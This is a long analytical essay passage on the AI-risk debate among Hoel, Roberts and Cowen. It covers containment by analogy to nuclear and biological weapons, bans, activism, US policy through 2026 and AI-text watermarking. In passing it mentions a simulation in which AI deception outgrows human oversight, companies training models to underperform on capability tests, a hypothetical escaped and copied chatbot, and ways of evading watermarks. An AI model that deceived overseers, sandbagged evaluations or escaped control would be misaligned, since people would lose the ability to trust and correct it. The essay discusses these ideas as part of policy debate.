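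His comparison with wildlife needs fewer assumptions. Hoel told Roberts that he had found an injured rabbit outside his door, called an animal rehabilitator and then gone home to eat a pizza with pork on it. People can be fond of animals and still build a car park over their habitat, and the animals will never know why. An AI could likewise harm us without competing with us or hating us. It would need enough power to do so, however, so the comparison is worrying only to the extent that people might lose control of AI.

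Roberts had been a sceptic for years. In 2014 he interviewed Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and was not persuaded. He used to say that people could unplug an AI that got out of hand. By his own account, the image of the campfire made the hair on his neck stand up and opened his mind to Hoel's more analytical arguments. He wavered during his interview with Hoel, saying that in his "saner moments" he saw only a primitive autocomplete and was imagining the menace. By the end he thought AI might be a watershed in human existence. His change of mind shows Hoel's skill as a writer, but the image that moved him is the weakest part of Hoel's case.

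Roberts also raised the view that being replaced by AI would be no great loss, since AI learns from human writing, music and art and so is perhaps only "the next level of us". Hoel answered that intellectuals could enjoy such ideas while there was no risk of their coming true. He compared this to saying at a party that you worship a dark lord of the galaxy, which is funny until the dark lord's messengers arrive. He expected people with children to take a different view. He added that if the successors were unconscious, it might be one of the worst futures imaginable.

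### Cowen asks for a model

On March 27, 2023, less than six weeks after the Bing essay, Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog. The post mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but not Hoel. The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Cowen argues that nobody can foresee where a radical technology will lead, just as nobody foresaw where fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead. He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future as unlikely, including the one in which everybody dies.

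Cowen also distrusts the way people talk themselves into alarm. In his view, it is easier to describe how the world might be destroyed than how a complicated good future would fit together, so people get gloomier the longer they argue about it. This may well be true of arguments on the internet. But destruction is easier to describe partly because destroying things is easier than building them, which is a reason to worry as well as a source of bias.

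Cowen argued that the printing press brought Lenin, Hitler and the wars of religion along with science and industry, and that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. Hoel had already rejected such comparisons on EconTalk. Earlier machines replaced human strength and dexterity, he said, but humans had conquered the world with their intelligence. A book could persuade people to do terrible things but couldn't make plans of its own.

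The two men agree more than this suggests. Both distrust detailed scenarios, and Hoel was not offering the kind of "nine-part argument" that Cowen makes fun of. They disagree about what to do when nobody can predict the outcome. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the stable world of the past few decades is ending anyway. This reply is weak because the world can become much less stable without any danger of extinction. His better argument is that AI could help with other existential risks.

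This second answer also creates a problem for Roberts and Hoel. Hoel had compared Altman to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, because he thought both men were accepting a risk of disaster in pursuit of a huge expected gain. His evidence was Altman's remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Roberts asked whether Altman was joking, and Hoel didn't know. Roberts, following the writer Nassim Taleb, said the aim should be to avoid ruin, whatever the expected value. That rule is clear if only one choice could lead to ruin, but if humanity might be ruined with or without AI, applying it requires comparing probabilities that nobody knows.

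One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* complained that Cowen was using his agnosticism about long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about immediate ones. An engineer can tell that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. This objection helps people who have a technical argument. Hoel has one, based on Minsky's box, but the rest of his case is mostly analogy.

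In May Cowen went on EconTalk himself. According to his post about the episode, the worriers "need to make a more convincing case". He also objected to the state power that their remedies would require. He asked Yudkowsky and his allies for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. He said there were many models of COVID and climate change, and people could examine their assumptions and test them against data. But after twenty years of discussion about AI, he said, "there isn't a single model done".

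Readers of *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* disagreed about whether this was true or even mattered. One pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the risk into a series of conditions that must all hold. Another had built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned with what people want until their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them, and alignment collapses. This reader sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". A third thought any such model would be a pretence of knowledge.

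Cowen was wrong to say that there were no models, but nobody had one that had passed a test against real data, and his March essay implies that nobody could. Epidemiologists had earlier epidemics to learn from, while no species has ever built a machine smarter than itself. If the future of AI is as unpredictable as Cowen says, we can infer very little about the danger from the lack of a good model. That unpredictability should also make us suspicious of reassuring numbers. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that the economist Robin Hanson puts the chance that a sudden leap in AI ends the world below 1%. A radical agnostic has no more reason to trust that figure than one of Yudkowsky's.

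### What had changed by 2026

Hoel suggested to Roberts that AI might be more general than people and as intelligent as the best of them in 2025 or 2030. He said the danger might be five years away or fifty. As of late 2026, the forecast looks accurate. The leading models have a wider range than any person, and in mathematics and programming they can do work that very few people could match. Cowen says that compared with public intellectuals like himself, the AIs are "just better at knowing things". He had earlier told the cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Tyler Cowen the Prototypic Polymath*, that he knew AGI when he saw it, and added, "I've seen it."

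Hoel was not always so impressed. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Sitemap* (2025) lists his headline "GPT-5's debut is slop". But by 2026 he was citing METR's estimates of the ever longer programming jobs that models can finish. He had considered Sydney harmless because it couldn't keep to a plan. A model that can finish a long programming job can keep to one, so it may still be safe, but not for that reason.

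His claim that companies release whatever they have has held up less well. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. The company first gave it to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare their defences. Microsoft had shown no such caution with Sydney. Still, a private company decided who would get a dangerous system and when, which is what Hoel objected to. Limiting access protects the public from hackers, but it does not show that Anthropic could control Mythos, which might still misbehave for the customers who have it.

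Cowen remains an optimist. He returned to EconTalk in February 2026 and, according to the Hoover Institution (2026), was bullish about AI in universities and not worried about its effect on work. In July he told DeepMind that he fully accepted the idea of very powerful AI but doubted that "AGI" was well defined, because he saw a continuum with no clear threshold. He expected people to have to rebuild all their institutions around such AI, which he said would take longer than a year or two, and thought they might do some of it badly.

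He also joined hundreds of economists and technologists in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. According to the Cato Institute's podcast, the statement warns of large-scale job losses and calls for guardrails to steer the technology. Cochrane criticised the signers for wanting to steer something they admit they don't understand. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as people did with the dangers of early aeroplanes. That could work for unemployment and perhaps for many kinds of accident, but it can't work for extinction, which is the danger Hoel had in mind.

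Cowen is less comfortable with his agnosticism than he was in 2023, when he used it mainly to argue for going ahead with AI. "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried," he told the DeepMind audience, because things feel pretty good now and can always get worse. In that talk he worried about politics and institutions, and he still thinks powerful AI will probably do more good than harm.

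## Can AI development be stopped? Containment, activism and the case against bans

Even people who agree that advanced AI is immoral or dangerous may think nobody can stop it. Roberts, who felt this strongly, told Hoel on EconTalk that making things better, faster and cheaper had been the essence of human life for the last few hundred years. Hoel thought governments could stop advanced AI without changing human nature, because only a few companies could build the AI he feared.

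### Battleships and alarm clocks

Hoel took this idea from "You and the Atom Bomb", an essay George Orwell wrote in 1945. Orwell thought the bomb's effects depended largely on how hard it was to make. If it had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism or ended the centralised police state. Because it seemed as hard to produce as a battleship, he expected fewer large wars and an indefinite "peace that is no peace".

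In his Bing essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel compared advanced AI to a battleship because so few organizations could build it. The large general-purpose models behind chatbots cost millions to train and needed experts who cost millions to hire. He also cited the administration budget of DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, which he said had risen from £780 million to £1,254 million in 2021. He argued that if only a handful of rich companies could make a technology, governments would know whom to regulate. He called this containment and thought it might be as "easy" as containing nuclear weapons, meaning very hard but possible.

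The DeepMind figure shows that AI research was expensive, but not what a rival would need to spend, because a company's annual budget pays for much more than one model. Hoel's argument also depended on costs staying high. He argued in a footnote that they were rising, and that regulation would raise them further by forcing companies to monitor and filter their systems. The second point is circular, because he was relying on high costs to make regulation possible.

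Hoel told Roberts that there were at most ten such companies and perhaps three. He said they could promise, voluntarily or under pressure, not to build an AI that beat every living person on every part of a big cognitive test. Search engines could still be as general as their makers liked. Roberts teased him for being naive, since a company could train its model to do badly on the test. Hoel said he would never rely on a test alone and saw it as one part of a larger plan backed by public pressure.

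### Warheads and germs

A reader who grew up during the Cold War told Hoel that emotional talk about nuclear weapons had accomplished very little. Hoel replied in the comments at The Intrinsic Perspective that the number of warheads had fallen from 30,000 to "around 1700 actually viable warheads".

Hoel didn't say whose warheads he meant, but the figures fit only the United States. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, and the country now deploys roughly 1,700. It keeps about 2,000 more in reserve, so Hoel was comparing a whole stockpile with part of one. The world total fell from a peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000 now. Disarmament was a real achievement by any of these counts, though the United States and Russia can still destroy each other. It also reduced existing weapons, whereas Hoel wanted to prevent a technology from arriving. Only nine countries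 have nuclear weapons, as he mentions in the Bing essay, and that is a better precedent for keeping AI in few hands.

Hoel's other example was the ban on biological weapons. No major state has an ongoing programme, he wrote, "and they easily could!" If he is right, this precedent is more encouraging than the nuclear one, because biological weapons are cheaper and easier to make. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous programme for most of the next two decades. The convention has no inspectors, so nobody can be as sure as Hoel was that every major state complies today.

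The reader also pointed out that nuclear weapons are useful only as a threat, so a government that gives them up doesn't lose a medicine or a source of tax revenue. Some people in progress studies draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history because they think of power stations rather than weapons. A reader of Roots of Progress, the newsletter of the progress writer Jason Crawford, warned against repeating the "heavy-handed, badly informed regulation that has all but killed nuclear power". The comment was about AI safety rules in general, but Hoel's plan carries the same risk. Germany has closed all its reactors, but no country has given up its nuclear weapons since Hoel wrote.

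### Panic first, plans later

The founder of a group that raises awareness of existential risk asked Hoel how regulation would work in practice. The founder wrote that rules about research or software seemed too easy to evade, and that controlling hardware looked difficult. Hoel answered that he had an essay coming on government regulation, but that it probably wouldn't be specific enough to satisfy an expert. He wanted AI to eventually get as much attention as climate change and nuclear weapons, "perhaps decades from now".

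By 2023 Hoel was defending this vagueness as an approach to activism. "Right now, you don't need a plan," he wrote. "You just need to panic." He asked readers to imagine a person in 1970 who was fully convinced of the dangers of climate change. That person would have had many good reasons to think that countries would never cooperate, and couldn't have known which technologies would help. Hoel thought the person should have protested until the public cared, rather than wait for a foolproof plan or give up because nobody had one.

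Hoel's example was the two climate activists who threw tomato soup at a glass-covered van Gogh painting in 2022. He hated the protest and thought that attacking beloved artworks probably backfired, but he came to believe that political will fades if nobody goes to extremes. He suggested throwing soup on the doors of OpenAI's office, though he ruled out violence. He also signed a Change.org petition asking Microsoft to unplug Bing, while admitting that it might be overblown or tongue-in-cheek.

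The name Hoel chose for the movement obscures his nonviolence. In Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, the conservative writer James Poulos objects to the slogan without naming Hoel. He notes that in *Dune* lore the revolt left Earth "a burnt husk", and he distrusts any movement modeled on a holy war.

A larger problem with the 1970 comparison is that stopping dangerous AI is more like cutting carbon emissions than cutting smog. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and American cities have much less smog as a result, but the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions more than doubled over the same half-century. Cutting smog cleans a country's air whatever its neighbours do, while a country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. Similarly, a country that stops developing dangerous AI gives up an advantage and may still suffer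 from a machine built elsewhere.

Hoel does not expect activism to work perfectly. He graded humanity's record on nuclear weapons and climate change as "solid Ds" and told Roberts that a middling job is sometimes enough. As evidence, he said it was astounding how rarely viruses escape from laboratories. Yet he also thought COVID had probably come from one, which is still disputed. If he was right, a single failure killed millions. A middling record is acceptable when humanity can survive the failures, but Hoel was warning about extinction.

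### Countries that would not sign

De Vries had argued in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* that even if most of the world agreed to a moratorium, North Korea would refuse and see a chance to get ahead of its enemies. He also named Iran and Russia. He thought it better for "more enlightened civilisations" to build strong AI first, with ethics institutes involved throughout. One of the institutes he listed, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, closed in 2024.

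Hoel answered this objection on EconTalk, though not in reply to de Vries. He said he was "not at all worried" about somebody in the middle of nowhere building AI, because North Korea lacks the capacity. In his view, only companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook had the data, talent and money.

This is a convincing answer about North Korea, but it leaves out China, which has all three. A ban would need China's agreement, and many progress writers think that is a fantasy. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis's newsletter *Faster, Please!*, discusses *AI 2040*, a scenario whose preferred plan is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until that year. Pethokoukis calls the premise absurd. He was judging that scenario, not Hoel's essays, but Hoel's plan would need a similar deal. The United States and the Soviet Union did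 sign arms treaties while they were bitter enemies, but by then each could count the other's missiles from space, and a rival's training runs are harder to count.

De Vries's own solution has a weakness that Hoel came close to identifying. When Roberts asked him to make the best case for Sam Altman, Hoel imagined Altman reasoning that he should build AI because somebody more reckless would if he didn't. De Vries makes the same argument about countries. Every competitor can believe it, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down.

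### Who would hold the power

If containment worked, a few companies and the governments supervising them would control the most powerful technology in the world. Orwell recognized this danger in weapons as hard to build as battleships, since he thought a cheap bomb might have brought down the police state. Hoel quotes that passage but uses only the half that supports his argument.

The pro-technology case against bans centres on the danger of concentrated power. Cowen, for example, complained that the worriers would empower the state. He also opposed the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute and many computer scientists asked for a six-month pause in training giant models. The blogger Zvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, wrote that Cowen "wasted no time amplifying every voice available in the opposing camp". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group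 fast.ai, shared the concern about power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways and might undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment. He wanted society to be able to defend itself as well as have others defend it.

None of these arguments was addressed to Hoel. His closest reply is that power over AI is already concentrated in companies nobody elected, and that the public should have a say. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to leave the big companies alone, but it doesn't answer Howard, who was defending wider access to the technology.

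Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, offered an alternative to both bans and inaction. He was responding to the pause letter and to Yudkowsky, who had said governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban. In April 2023, Thierer wrote on the blog Technology Liberation Front that he had covered technology panics for 31 years and that this one was growing faster than any other. With two co-authors, he argued that civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and the courts already apply to AI, and that officials could develop new tools when "actual, rather than anticipated" problems appeared. He also quoted Bloomberg's editors, who thought a six-month pause would make little difference but feared it would grow into general opposition to progress.

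This advice, like Cochrane's, suits harms that people survive. It also requires a product that its maker can take back. A regulator can recall a faulty medical device, but may not be able to recall the most capable AI.

Yudkowsky's proposal also raises a difficulty for Hoel, who asks activists to be peaceful. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but laws ultimately depend on force, and a worldwide ban would need some way to deal with a country that ignored it.

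### What the battleship comparison missed

Hoel was right that the most advanced AI would stay expensive. In January 2025 he wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective about Stargate, a planned $500 billion computing project for OpenAI. An American aircraft carrier, by comparison, costs about $13 billion. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can compete at the frontier.

Hoel was wrong to think that this would keep AI in few hands. The second battleship of a class costs nearly as much as the first, but a trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Hoel knew that models could be copied, since he had warned about a million copies of an escaped Sydney, but he didn't notice that this weakened his comparison. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and nobody can recall it.

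People were arguing about this within months of the Bing essay. In a leaked memo, a Google employee claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" and that open-source models would dominate. The 2023 post *AI 11 in search of a moat* doubted this, but conceded that the world was closer to it than the writer had thought. The memo overstated its case, since the leading models of late 2026 still belong to a few companies that keep their weights private. But the best open-weight models are only some months behind.

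Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers keep up with the leader. They can learn from the leader's answers without repeating all of its work, and the leader can't sell a chatbot without showing people its answers.

Whether a gap of months is enough depends on what people are afraid of. If the danger begins at a certain level of ability, containment only delays it, because many others will reach that level soon after the leaders do. But the few leading companies are the right ones to watch, as Hoel said, if the danger comes from whichever system is the strongest.

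### Washington withdraws a model

The best evidence that a government can contain AI came from an administration that had promised not to regulate it much. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that, according to EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), proposed working with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". Another order, on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary system for companies to share advanced models with the government before release. The Hoover Institution described it as less ambitious than a version Trump had withdrawn the month before. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause stating that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

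Within about two weeks the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then appeared to be limited to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which reports both events, calls the result an involuntary licensing system in all but name. Its author complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

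In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a pause, said he thought the government had acted "like a clown show", for a foolish reason, but had proved that it could pause AI. Hoel might have drawn the same conclusion. Shapira was partly right. The government could withdraw Fable quickly because one company ran it on computers under that company's control, as one would expect from the battleship argument. The same order would have been useless against a model whose weights were already public. The order also restricted who could use Fable but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one, and by December a later version of Fable was publicly available.

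Critics of state power could also cite the episode. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* argues that government is not a neutral judge of AI safety, because it also funds AI, buys it and uses it in war. It warns that voluntary cooperation might turn into "an unofficial system of AI governance". That phrase fairly describes a system in which officials can withdraw a product under unwritten rules. A published law with clear tests would meet much of this objection, but it would also be the mandatory licensing that the June order disclaimed.

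### Has activism worked?

The petition did not get Bing's chatbot shut down, but Microsoft did restrain it. Hoel told Roberts that the scandal had probably made companies take safety more seriously, because they hate public criticism. Bad publicity explains Microsoft's haste more simply than the petition does, though Hoel counted both as public pressure. The larger campaign for a six-month pause failed, and companies kept training bigger models.

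By late 2026, AI had the political attention Hoel wanted. It was an issue in the American midterm elections, Congress was considering bills on advanced models, and governments and companies had signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. None of this yet limits what a company may build. It is also unclear whether Hoel contributed to this attention, since far more prominent people, including some who run AI companies, had been warning about the technology for years.

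The public may not share Hoel's worries. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, writes that ordinary Americans who oppose a new data centre mostly complain about the power, land and water it uses. He thinks professional activists have a grander motive, and that the people who once called climate change the ultimate challenge now present AI as humanity's "Final Boss". That description fits Hoel, who told AI campaigners to copy climate campaigners, though Pethokoukis was writing about a whole class of activists. If he is right about ordinary voters, a movement can grow large without much panic about humanity's survival, and cheaper electricity might be enough to satisfy it.

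### From a ban to watermarks and back

Hoel's demands became much more modest after 2023. In a *New York Times* essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) reprinted, he asked for a "Clean Internet Act" to deal with AI-generated text and images. He cited a study of scientific peer reviews in which "meticulous", a word common in chatbot text, had become almost 3,400% more common in a year at one AI conference. He compared this to pollution, because each person gains by using cheap AI content while everyone shares the damage to culture. He therefore thought only a law could stop it.

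The law would have required watermarks. In January 2025 Hoel urged Trump to order them, and explained how they work. A program slightly changes its choice of words, in a pattern that software can detect but readers can't see. In one common method, the program uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary in half before each word, and then favours one half. A person's writing will use the favoured half about 50% of the time. If the program uses it 70% of the time, a person would match that rate by chance in less than one in ten million 200-word passages, but in about one in 17 comments of 20 words. A watermark should therefore identify a student's AI-written essay far more reliably than a single short post by a political bot, another of Hoel's targets.

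Hoel claimed that his plan had "zero downside", but readers of The Intrinsic Perspective disagreed. One worried that a university might reject an applicant whose honest work had been flagged by mistake. Another predicted an expensive arms race between enforcers and evaders. Hoel had already discussed the best-known evasion, asking a second AI to paraphrase the text. He argued that newer watermarks are in the meaning and order of ideas, so they can survive a change of wording. But a cheat can also turn off the watermark in an open-weight model and use it to write the whole text. The spread of such models weakens this mild proposal too, although watermarks would still catch the many people who don't try to evade them.

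Some companies have since taken small steps that he said they wouldn't take. Business Report's *Tech companies are fighting the AI "slop" they helped create* lists LinkedIn, YouTube, TikTok and Substack among the platforms that now identify, remove or limit such material. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered guidance on watermarking AI images and video, but only for state departments and agencies, according to RightsTech's *CA's Newsom Issues AI Executive Order After Trump Push* (2026).

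In the 2025 essay, Hoel stressed that his order would dictate nothing about the capabilities of "these amazing (sometimes scarily-so) models". He was trying to persuade a Republican government that disliked regulation, so he may have wanted more than he proposed. He also wrote that he was shocked when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold is close to a legal version of Orwell's test.

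In September 2026 Hoel still called for a ban, but a narrower one than he had proposed in 2021. It would cover AI that builds smarter AI, the feedback loop whose details he had once thought unimportant. This ban would be harder to enforce than the order against Fable, because the government could see that Fable was on sale, while a company can use its AI to build a better one for months before the public sees either.
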